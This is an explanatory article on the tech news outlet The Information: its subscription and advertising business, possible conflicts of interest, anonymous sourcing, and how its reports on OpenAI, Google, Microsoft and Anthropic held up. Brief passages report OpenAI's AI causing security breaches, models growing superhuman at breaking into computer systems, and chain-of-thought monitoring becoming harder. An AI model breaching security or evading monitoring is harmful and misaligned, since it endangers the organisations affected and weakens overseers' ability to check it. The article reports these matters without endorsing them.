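# The Information and its reporting on AI companies

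## The outlet, its business and how it gets its stories

The Information is a subscription news site about the technology business. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in San Francisco in December 2013 and still owns and runs it. The site publishes fewer stories than most of its rivals, keeps nearly all of them behind a paywall, and tries to publish only what other outlets don't have. That has made it one of the main outlets for leaked news from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors, usually from unnamed sources.

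Most people who hear The Information's news about AI companies never see the original article, only another outlet's summary. So it helps to know who pays for the reporting and how the reporters find things out before asking how well any particular report held up.

### Subscriptions first, advertising later

Lessin had spent eight years at the Journal, and technology coverage had come to seem repetitive and sensational to her, according to American Journalism Review's *‘The Information’ Website Launches; Access is Subscription-Only* (2013). She also had a commercial complaint. Too many media companies, she said in Digiday's *How Jessica Lessin used her reporting chops to build The Information*, were "rushing to give away their tech content to Google and Facebook". So she and seven colleagues launched a site that charged $39 a month or $399 a year and had no other source of revenue. (One of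 the stories on it that first month was about "deep learning" at Apple.)

Lessin started the company with family money and kept full ownership. Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside (The) Information* (2016) reports that she wouldn't say how much money it was, except that it wasn't "tens of millions". She based the $399 subscription price on the Wall Street Journal, whose full subscription cost about the same. She based the coverage plan on interviews with six people in tech and finance whom she considered typical customers. They pointed her toward exclusives and data-heavy analysis, and she left news from press releases to other outlets.

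By late 2016 the business was cash-flow positive, with about 10,000 subscribers and a staff of about 20, ten of them reporters. It had just added a $10,000-a-year tier for professional investors, who got private monthly calls and in-person briefings with the reporting team. Five years after the launch it had 23 reporters, and subscriptions still brought in over 90 percent of revenue, according to Digiday's *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism*. Lessin was pleased to have no salespeople. By 2022 it had about 45,000 paid subscribers. The next year it launched The Information Pro, a $999 subscription with charts, proprietary data and reader surveys, according to Axios' *The Information launches new subscription product for data and charts* (2023).

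The basic price has hardly changed. New subscribers in 2026 still pay $399, although The Information's *Individual Subscriptions* page lists a renewal price of $499. Pro costs $749 in the first year and $999 after that. The newsroom has grown more than the price. In January 2026, the site's editorial list had 37 names, including the data journalist, the design director and the host of its streaming show.

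For a decade, The Information's lack of advertising was part of its appeal. In December 2023, Charlotte Klein of Vanity Fair still wrote of "ad-free scoops", in a passage reproduced in *How The Information has thrived in the past decade* (Roush, 2023). The outlet did take sponsorship from Goldman Sachs, Comcast and Alibaba for its early conferences, but Lessin kept the sponsors off the stage.

That description no longer fits. By April 2026 The Information was offering companies prominent messages across its articles, app and homepage, full takeovers of newsletters, and sponsorship of editorial projects such as its tracker of upcoming stock market listings. It also runs articles labeled "Partner Content", with the byline The Information Partnerships. The Information's *Partner Content* archive has three how-to articles about Google's Gemini from between April 30 and June 3, 2026, including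 *How to Create Presentation Outlines in Seconds with Google Gemini*. Google, which the newsroom covers closely, presumably paid for these.

Lessin told a podcast in September 2026 that revenue and profit had risen 30 percent in the first half of the year, after growth in the "high 20s" in 2025 (Roush, 2026, *The Information's Lessin explains its growth*). The growth came from advertising and sponsorships. Subscriptions were holding up, but she called them "definitely the harder part of the business." Media Survey's *Masthead Spot-Check*, an undated trade column, had already remarked that they seemed to be plateauing. Lessin's percentages come without dollar figures, so it's hard to tell how big the advertising side now is.

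### Possible conflicts of interest

In a letter that was on The Information's "About Us" page in January 2026, Lessin acknowledges that the outlet sometimes does business deals with companies it covers, and adds, "Those never affect coverage." The letter doesn't describe any procedure for ensuring this.

Lessin's friendships are an older concern. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), was a groomsman at her wedding in 2012. Her husband, Sam Lessin, sold a start-up to Facebook in 2010 and worked there until 2014; he later wrote a weekly column for The Information. The venture capitalist John Doerr joined the outlet's advisory board. In November 2016 Lessin defended Facebook in an opinion piece for The New York Times, and the paper's public editor, Liz Spayd, criticized the piece for minimizing her ties to the company. A representative of The Information replied that Lessin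 had submitted a longer disclosure than the Times printed, according to Digiday. Meta is now one of the companies competing hardest for AI researchers, so the friendship with Zuckerberg is relevant to the outlet's AI coverage, but only as a possible conflict of interest.

Lessin replies that soft coverage would ruin her. "You earn respect by being tough, not writing puff pieces," she told Columbia Journalism Review. Some of the outlet's stories support her claim. A 4,000-word investigation of Tony Fadell, the founder of the Google-owned device maker Nest, quoted an executive who complained that he behaved like a tyrant. Fadell later stepped down. After another article exposed the finances of the streaming service Quibi, its chief executive, Meg Whitman, compared reporters to sexual predators and then apologized, according to a New York Times profile excerpted by Talking Biz News.

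Her argument is decent, but it only covers subscribers. Someone who invests in AI companies, or competes with them, gains from accurate bad news and will pay for it. An advertiser, however, may well be the company in the story, and wants something different.

In a May 2024 essay for The Atlantic, "Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI", Lessin criticized other publishers for selling developers such as OpenAI licenses to use their articles. She argued that publishers were absolving the developers of having already taken their work, and repeating the mistake they had made a decade earlier with Facebook and other platforms, when they pursued technology companies' money at the expense of their own business. But a license brings a publisher money now, and often credit and links in a chatbot's answers, while a copyright suit takes years and may fail. The Atlantic announced its own agreement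 with OpenAI within days of publishing her essay.

The Information has since built its own AI tool, which by June 2026 let Pro subscribers ask questions and get answers drawn from over a decade of its reporting, organization charts and data. This roughly follows her advice to keep the archive and sell access to it directly. The outlet's sales material for Pro mentions no license to an AI developer. The Gemini articles are a different kind of transaction, but through them The Information does take AI companies' money in some form.

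### The AI desk and its customers

Amir Efrati, who helped launch the site after nine years at the Journal, is its co-executive editor. Stephanie Palazzolo writes AI Agenda, a subscriber-only newsletter that goes out four times a week, according to The Information's *Newsletters* page. Other reporters cover both technology and finance. Aaron Holmes and Cory Weinberg wrote about hackers who used the chatbots Claude and Grok to automate attacks on banks. Ryan Barwick reported that OpenAI planned to buy Google's AI chips. Six reporters shared the byline on The Information's account of Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Jing Yang runs the Asia bureau from Hong Kong, and Lessin says the outlet's reporters in China were the first to report on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer.

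The same reporters compile reference material, which Pro subscribers pay extra for. Organization charts show who reports to whom inside a company. The charts covered more than 4,000 people at nearly 50 companies when Pro launched in 2023, and more than 65 companies by June 2026. The Generative AI Database lists over 700 companies that had raised more than $187 billion in total. Another database maps more than 20 of the largest clusters of AI server chips, including some that are only planned, and a third follows more than 25 start-ups that design such chips. The Information says it built these tools for the newsroom first, which makes sense because a chart of a company's management also lists people who might know about a project.

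The Information's subscribers in 2016 included ten of the eleven most highly valued technology companies, as well as Zuckerberg and Evan Spiegel of Snap. The later New York Times profile also named Jeff Bezos as a subscriber and Google and Goldman Sachs as corporate clients. By 2022, about a third of readers worked in financial services. The investor Vinod Khosla says in a testimonial on the Pro page that the reporting sometimes leads him to investments.

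These readers want to know what a rival will release and when, what it costs, who has quit, and who is about to raise money. A story about AI safety has to compete with that, and it has the best chance when it is also a story about a company's plans: a deal, a quarrel among executives, a delayed product. Research on safety that changes nobody's business this quarter is a harder sell. (That's an inference from the customer list. The Information doesn't publish its reasons for choosing stories.)

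### Where the stories come from

Martin Peers, then the managing editor, told Digiday, "We are charging a lot and we can't just publish anything." Lessin pressed reporters to get new and specific details into every story. Because AI labs tightly control their announcements, reporters mostly have to get those details from people who aren't authorized to speak.

An anonymous source is someone whose identity the reporter knows but doesn't publish. Readers usually learn only what access the person had. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, which The Information published in September 2026, uses the standard phrase "people familiar with the matter". Other stories rest on firmer evidence, such as an executive's remarks to the whole staff or a legal record. One much-read article drew on an OpenAI founder's deposition, which is sworn testimony for a lawsuit. Subscribers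 also supply tips, and some of those who do appear in the stories themselves. In the early years, Lessin ran a channel on the messaging service Slack where subscribers could talk to reporters, and it produced many leads.

Reporters also take their findings to the companies, though they don't always seem to get an honest answer. Efrati once complained on Twitter that public relations people would do far better to decline to comment than to lie to a reporter.

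The "About Us" page has a tip line but no corrections policy and no rules for anonymous sources. The newsroom may well have such rules, but readers can't learn from the page how many sources a story needs or whether an editor must know who they are.

Readers without a subscription can see only an article's headline and first few sentences. Subscribers can read the whole article, including how it describes its sources, but it doesn't name them and often doesn't include the documents. Sources are kept secret because people can lose their jobs over a leak, as some did in connection with the 2026 report on OpenAI's Astra model. As a result, readers usually have to wait to check a story until the company confirms it, a court releases a document, or another outlet finds its own sources.

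Even then, the confirmation may be partial. According to the standards-body story, the three companies were discussing a shared organization to set standards for the AI industry. On September 15, 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's acknowledgment that it was working with both competitors on safety. That makes the story much more believable, but it doesn't confirm the talks about a standards body.

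### What the beat covers

The AI coverage often uses a few technical terms. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. These steps, mostly in ordinary language, are called its chain of thought.

Most of The Information's scoops are about companies rather than techniques. In March 2023 it reported that Google's two rival AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, were working together on a model called Gemini; Google merged the labs a few weeks later. In 2024 it reported that Microsoft was training a large model of its own, MAI-1, and had agreed to pay about $650 million to Inflection, a start-up whose leaders and staff it was hiring. That summer it reported that Character.AI, a chatbot company, was in talks with larger rivals,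 before Google hired the founders. It wrote about Amazon's Olympus model shortly before Amazon released a family of models under a different name, Nova. In 2025 it covered Meta's hiring of OpenAI researchers and of Daniel Gross, who ran Safe Superintelligence, which he had founded with OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. It has also covered Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati.

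By autumn 2026 safety had become a regular part of this beat. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, from September, opens with OpenAI rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary, brought the terms to a wider public. Earlier in the year the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would get access to the other's commercially available models through the ordinary programming interface, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. Leaving out unreleased models is a serious limit, because testing a model after its release can't prevent the release of a dangerous one. The summary also shows how a story can change when another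 outlet repeats it. Its headline describes the companies as currently in talks, while the original headline describes them as having neared a deal.

In October, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The article presents them as proposals the industry has discussed rather than as OpenAI's own plans. In one of them, judging by the headline, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. AI Agenda followed with a skeptical piece, *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, on how hard it is to control the pace of AI development, and how much harder it is to get every leading developer to agree on how to do it.

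In November, The Information published *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The start-up was Goodfire, which tries to work out why AI models behave as they do and counts Anthropic among its backers. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The same day, the AI Agenda newsletter *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* added that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire. It described the talks as being about "a possible acquisition or partnership". The first article's headline left out the possibility of a partnership, which would be a much smaller deal than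 a $5 billion purchase.

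## Reports on research and leadership in 2023 and 2024

The Goodfire story is too recent to judge. The Information's reports from 2023 and 2024 are easier to check, because OpenAI has since released the models they described and several of the people involved have testified in court. Most of what the reporters wrote has proved accurate, though readers and other outlets often drew conclusions from it that were wrong.

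### Bard and ShareGPT

In March 2023 The Information reported that the AI researcher Jacob Devlin had quit Google after warning its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other top executives about Bard, the company's new chatbot. Devlin complained that the Bard team appeared to be relying on data from ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. According to a summary by the technology site Thurrott, some Google employees thought this would have broken OpenAI's terms of service, and Devlin went straight from Google to OpenAI. One source told The Information that Google had since stopped using the data.

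Google denied the story. A spokesman, Chris Pappas, told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." According to BGR, when The Verge then asked whether Google had ever used ChatGPT data for Bard, Pappas replied that he could share only the previous day's statement.

That denial is in the present tense, so it's compatible with the report. If Google had used the data and then stopped, Pappas and The Information's source were both telling the truth. A company that could honestly have said "never" had every reason to say it, which makes the story more believable to me-too skeptics of corporate statements, but a refusal to answer isn't an admission. The claim still depends on The Information's unnamed sources. (Even the wording is uncertain for anyone without a subscription: Thurrott quotes the article as saying that the team appeared to be "relying on" ShareGPT,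 and BGR quotes "relying heavily on".)

### Why OpenAI's board fired Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in solidarity. By Monday afternoon, more than 95 percent of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. The directors explained almost nothing in the meantime, so reporters with sources inside the company had little competition in covering the story.

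The Information published a possible explanation that same evening in a short item headlined "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI ‘Safety’ Before Ousting Altman". It wrote below the headline that the divisions "could explain" the abrupt departure. In the full article, *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’*, four reporters cited people with knowledge of the situation and wrote that the firing "followed" arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough.

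The Information had a transcript of the OpenAI staff meeting that followed Sam Altman's firing. At least two employees asked Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Sutskever said they could call it a coup, but he disagreed and saw it as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to make sure OpenAI's artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable tasks. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to run such an important company, Sutskever conceded that there was something "not ideal" about it.

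None of this establishes a motive. The closest the article's opening comes is reporting that some employees took the exchange to imply that Sutskever may have felt Altman was commercializing the technology too quickly. That is only their impression of one of the four directors who voted.

OpenAI's executives rejected the safety explanation. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo the next day that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board." Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, wrote on X that the directors' reasoning was "completely different" from a specific disagreement on safety. BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology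 officer, also said after Altman's return that the events had nothing to do with AI safety. But none of the three had been on the board when it voted, and all of them had to hold together a company of frightened employees. Platformer wrote at the time that the official explanations "didn't add up".

The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the episode. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board, and that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This is better evidence than a memo from an executive, though it's still OpenAI's summary of a review that OpenAI commissioned. In a later story about OpenAI firing the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, The Information wrote that the investigation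 had "exonerated" Altman. That seems too generous, because WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original statement about candor accurately described its reasons.

The former directors have given similar accounts. In May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to remove Altman, argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Two years later, Toner testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. She said there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's removal and described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and candor and his "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026).

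Sutskever's testimony was harsher. He had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and put it in a 52-page document at the board's request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also confirmed that Altman had pitted executives against one another. In recorded testimony, Murati likewise said she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

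So The Information was right that people at OpenAI were arguing about safety. Later reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal supports this. Shortly before the firing, the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman over dinner about friction between safety advocates and the commercial side of the company, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*. But the idea that this argument caused the firing looks mostly wrong, because the evidence about Altman's honesty was collected over a year and wasn't a reaction to a quarrel over safety that autumn.

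Concerns about AGI safety are hard to separate completely from concerns about Altman's honesty. OpenAI's charter gave the board the power to halt the company's work on AGI, and directors can't use that power sensibly if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them. Sutskever made this connection at the trial, when he testified that behavior like Altman's doesn't help people reach a "grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely as one such goal.

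### Q* and the letter to the board

On November 22, the day after Altman's return, a more exciting explanation for his firing appeared when The Information reported that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough that would let it develop far more powerful models. Researchers had used it to build Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a model that could solve math problems it hadn't seen before. Reuters published its own story about Q*, with an addition that spread much more widely: several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity.

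Reuters was open about its thin sourcing for the letter in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Its account of the letter came from two unnamed people. The reporters hadn't been able to see a copy, and the researchers who wrote it hadn't answered their questions. The two sources called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances. One also said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed that description, saying the message had only alerted employees to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

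Alex Heath of The Verge then contradicted this account, citing a source who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this was one anonymous source against Reuters' two. The number of sources is weak evidence of which report is right, since two people can share the same mistaken belief and one person in a position to know can be right.

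A week later, in the AI Agenda newsletter, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information described her outlet's article as "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters'. That's a fair description of how it handled the letter. However, Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* noted that both outlets had linked the breakthrough to Altman's firing, and that subsequent reporting hadn't borne out the link. Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year weakens the link further. It is still unclear whether anybody sent a letter.

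The research was real, though, and *Understanding AI* tried to work out what Q* was from papers OpenAI had already published. In 2021 OpenAI had released 8,500 grade-school math problems along with a method for solving them. One model writes 100 step-by-step answers to a problem, a second model called a verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a single model 30 times larger. In May 2023 OpenAI reported even better results from having the verifier check every step. But the verifier learned from human feedback on 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, which would be hard to scale up much further.

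Understanding AI guessed that Q* combined a language model with the kind of search that DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, ideally trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. Since OpenAI had still been paying people to check solutions as of the May paper, any breakthrough had to be only a few months old.

This was a good guess about the date. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the first convincing results came in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. They gave him confidence that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models by getting pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. Pachocki doesn't mention Q*, so equating it with RLSlow is an inference, although the dates and subject fit. The guess about the method seems to have been half right.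 A later OpenAI system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought but doesn't mention searching through possible moves as AlphaGo did.

Pachocki's essay also bears on the supposed letter. On the night of those results he stayed at the office with a colleague, "Szymon", trying to take in the prospect of machines much smarter than themselves and wondering how to alert people, rather than thinking about products or benchmark scores. So at least some OpenAI researchers were alarmed by their own work months before the crisis, and a warning letter isn't far-fetched. But Pachocki quit in support of Altman on the night Altman was fired. So did Szymon Sidor, presumably the colleague in the essay, according to a New York Times account carried by Deccan Herald. That account also describes, as background to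 the crisis, Pachocki's promotion to a position alongside Sutskever, whom nobody in research had outranked. If alarm about this research had driven the firing, one might have expected Pachocki and Sidor to support it.

### From Strawberry to o1

In July 2024, Reuters reported the project's next code name, Strawberry. Citing one person and internal documents, it said OpenAI was working on a new approach to reasoning. The Star carried the report as *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology* (2024).

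The Information reported in August, citing two people who had been involved in the effort, that Strawberry was the new name for Q* and that researchers aimed to launch it in a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, as soon as that fall. It could solve unfamiliar math problems, had also been trained on programming, and wasn't limited to technical questions. OpenAI employees had shown colleagues how it solved Connections, the New York Times word puzzle. The chatbot version was smaller and simpler, and the reporters weren't sure it would be good enough to launch that year.

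On the same day, the newsletter reported that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry to American national security officials and was using it to develop its next flagship model, Orion. The Information attributed its account of the demonstrations to one person with direct knowledge of the meetings, and credited Reuters with revealing Strawberry first.

On September 10, 2024, The Information reported that Strawberry would come to ChatGPT within two weeks, citing two people who had tested it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports* (2024). OpenAI released it two days later under the name o1. The company said the model spent more time computing before it answered and could solve multi-step problems in math and coding, Fortune (2024) reported. The Information's sources had described it the same way.

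This story held up best of those covered here. It is also the easiest kind to get right, because testers know what a model can do and often know when it is due. Stories about board decisions are harder, since nobody outside the boardroom knows exactly why the directors voted as they did.

### The slowdown report

Two months after o1's release, The Information published *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, which probably did more than any other story to shape the public argument about AI progress that winter.

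AI developers relied on scaling laws, formulas, fitted to experimental results, that predict how much a model improves with more computing power, data and size. A 2022 paper known as Chinchilla found, for example, that a fourfold increase in computing power calls for doubling both the size of the model and the amount of training data. The researchers tested this on models of up to 16 billion parameters and didn't determine whether it held for much larger ones, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. Companies were spending on the assumption that scaling would keep improving their models.

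The Information's article opens by reporting that more and more people were using AI products, but that the "basic building blocks" underneath them, large language models such as the GPT series, appeared to be improving more slowly. OpenAI was therefore developing new techniques to make up for the slowdown, and Google was making changes after similar difficulties.

The details about Orion came from OpenAI employees. Orion performed better than OpenAI's existing models, but its improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3, as quoted in Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?*. It was better at language tasks but not reliably better at some other tasks, such as coding. Anonymous staff also told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, which suggests that early results raised hopes that later training did not meet. OpenAI had formed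 a "foundations team" to look for ways to keep improving its models as new training data ran short, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024).

The word "GPT" in the headline refers to models that improved mainly through bigger pretraining, and the slowdown the article described was in those models. OpenAI was shifting its effort toward reasoning models such as o1, which improve through reinforcement learning after pretraining and through extra computation while they answer.

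Coverage for a wider audience left out much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* said that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling". Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit* changed "not reliably better" at coding to no improvement at all. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* cited the report as one sign that an AI bubble might be closer to deflating.

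Reporting from other newsrooms supported the narrower claim. Bloomberg reported that week that Orion was disappointing, that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that the timing of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was uncertain. Reuters reported that leading AI scientists and people within OpenAI saw serious obstacles to further progress. Bloomberg's account is more useful because trouble at three companies is harder to blame on one botched training run.

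Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". OpenAI insiders also disputed the idea of a slowdown, according to Marketing AI Institute. But Altman was responding more to the headlines than to the article. Someone could believe both that o1 had opened a new route to better models and that Orion was a letdown.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the release showed that The Information's sources had described the model accurately. Altman warned in advance that it wasn't a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks", as Fortune (2025) reported, but said it felt like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI said that it made things up less often and that testers found it more emotionally intelligent. These may well have been real improvements, but OpenAI would probably have announced a large jump in test scores if it had one. Within months, it was withdrawing GPT-4.5 from its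 service for developers in favor of a cheaper model.

In 2025, *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* extended this reporting to reasoning models. OpenAI had published impressive test results for a new reasoning model in December 2024, but two people involved in its development told The Information that most of the gains vanished when researchers turned it into the chat version called o3. The subheading presented OpenAI's troubles as a sign of "slowing AI progress across the industry", but added that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help.

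The researchers' expectation has held up much better than the diagnosis. Whatever happened to Orion, AI as a whole did not stop improving. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing research tasks that took them four to eight hours, although more than half of the successful tasks still needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems and are starting to push the boundaries of science.

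That doesn't settle the question about pretraining. Today's models combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, so their overall progress doesn't show how much each part contributed. Pretraining could have kept yielding less while reinforcement learning more than made up for it. A proper test would compare models that differ only in the amount of pretraining. GPT-4.5 is the closest the public has seen to such a test, and it fits the report of a slowdown.

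Pachocki's essay has one piece of evidence to the contrary. He lists "improved pretraining performance" among the reasons it's getting harder to monitor models through their chains of thought, and says it has made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. He gives no figures, but if he's right, pretraining was producing gains again by 2026, and the trouble with Orion was a problem OpenAI could work on rather than a limit of the method. The foundations team was looking for that kind of improvement in 2024.

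## Reports on deals, money and chips, and how they held up

Reports about deals are harder to judge than reports about finished models. Executives change partners and investors back out, so a reporter can describe a plan accurately and still look wrong a year later. Revenue figures are also hard to judge, because two people can honestly give different totals for the same month.

### Stargate

On March 29, 2024, Gardizy and Efrati's *Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer* reported that the two companies were planning a data center for a supercomputer with millions of AI chips. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*, the sources were three people who had taken part in the confidential talks. The $100 billion figure came from one person who had spoken with Altman about it and another who had seen some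 of Microsoft's cost estimates.

Microsoft would probably pay, and its executives wanted to launch Stargate as soon as 2028, according to Quartz's summary. Stargate would be the largest of five installations. The plan could cost more than $115 billion, over three times what Microsoft had spent on servers, buildings and other equipment the year before. Microsoft told Reuters, in a story carried by Deccan Herald (2024), that it was "always planning for the next generation of infrastructure innovations", which neither confirmed nor denied the plan.

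When Altman announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, most of the plan had changed. The investors were now SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, while Microsoft was only a technology partner. They intended to spend $500 billion over four years on a string of data centers, starting with $100 billion immediately. The total was five times the figure in The Information's headline, but that figure was for a single supercomputer, so the difference is little help in judging the reporting. The name "Stargate" is too unusual to have been a lucky guess, so the sources clearly knew about a real project.

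By September 2025 the partners had named five more American sites, bringing planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts out of an intended 10. OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.6 the year before, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. So most of Stargate was still a plan when 2026 began. OpenAI was still seeking more capacity in October 2026, when it was negotiating an investment from the United Arab Emirates that would include an option to lease computing capacity in the region, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.

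### The AGI clause

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had an unusual provision called the AGI clause. Once OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft's license wouldn't cover the technology that followed.

On December 26, 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

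The definition determines who can use OpenAI's most powerful systems. Under OpenAI's public definition, which compares a system's abilities with people's, the board could declare a new model AGI and withhold it from Microsoft. A profit test makes this much harder for a company that was losing billions of dollars a year. OpenAI might build a system that outperformed people at most jobs and still have to give Microsoft access to it, because nobody had yet worked out how to make $100 billion from it. A very popular chatbot with advertisements could also meet the profit test without being AGI in any ordinary sense.

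There is something to be said for the profit test, though. A board that wanted to escape the contract would have been tempted to call an ordinary model AGI, and a number is harder to bend than a judgment. (Not impossible, since "could generate" still leaves somebody to estimate future profits.)

Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract had two triggers. The board could still declare AGI on its own, while the profit test belonged to a separate category called "sufficient AGI", which was added in 2023 and needed Microsoft's agreement. If Wired is right, The Information had found a real term of the contract, but the widely repeated claim that the companies "define AGI as $100 billion in profits" left out the board's power to declare it.

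OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 replaced much of this arrangement. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in the new for-profit company. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end those rights. A declaration could still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research. The companies' announcement contained no profit threshold, so there is no official figure to compare with the $100 billion.

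The companies amended the contract again in April 2026, leaving very few terms that depend on AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of what its technology achieves, and Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. In June 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati based the $3.4 billion figure in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* on what Altman had told employees. They compared it with The Information's earlier figure of $1.6 billion for late 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of that year at $2 billion, 25 percent higher. Because sales were doubling about every six months, a few weeks' difference between the dates of the two late-2023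 figures could explain a good part of the gap.

The Information's report on OpenAI's next big revenue milestone matched the company's own statements better. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) relayed annualized figures of $21.4 billion for the end of 2025 and $25 billion for the end of February 2026, from one person who knew the number. Friar had already announced that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. OpenAI's actual sales that year were $13.1 billion, according to CNBC's sources, as cited by The Daily Upside, so reading $21.4 billion as the year's revenue would overstate it by more than 60 percent. Both figures can be correct because annualized revenue is projected from recent sales, and a fast-growing company sells far more in December than in January.

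In February 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had told investors to expect $12 billion of revenue in 2027, or as much as $34.5 billion if things went very well. Anthropic took in $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Reuters in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The Information was reporting Anthropic's own projections, so the underestimate was the company's.

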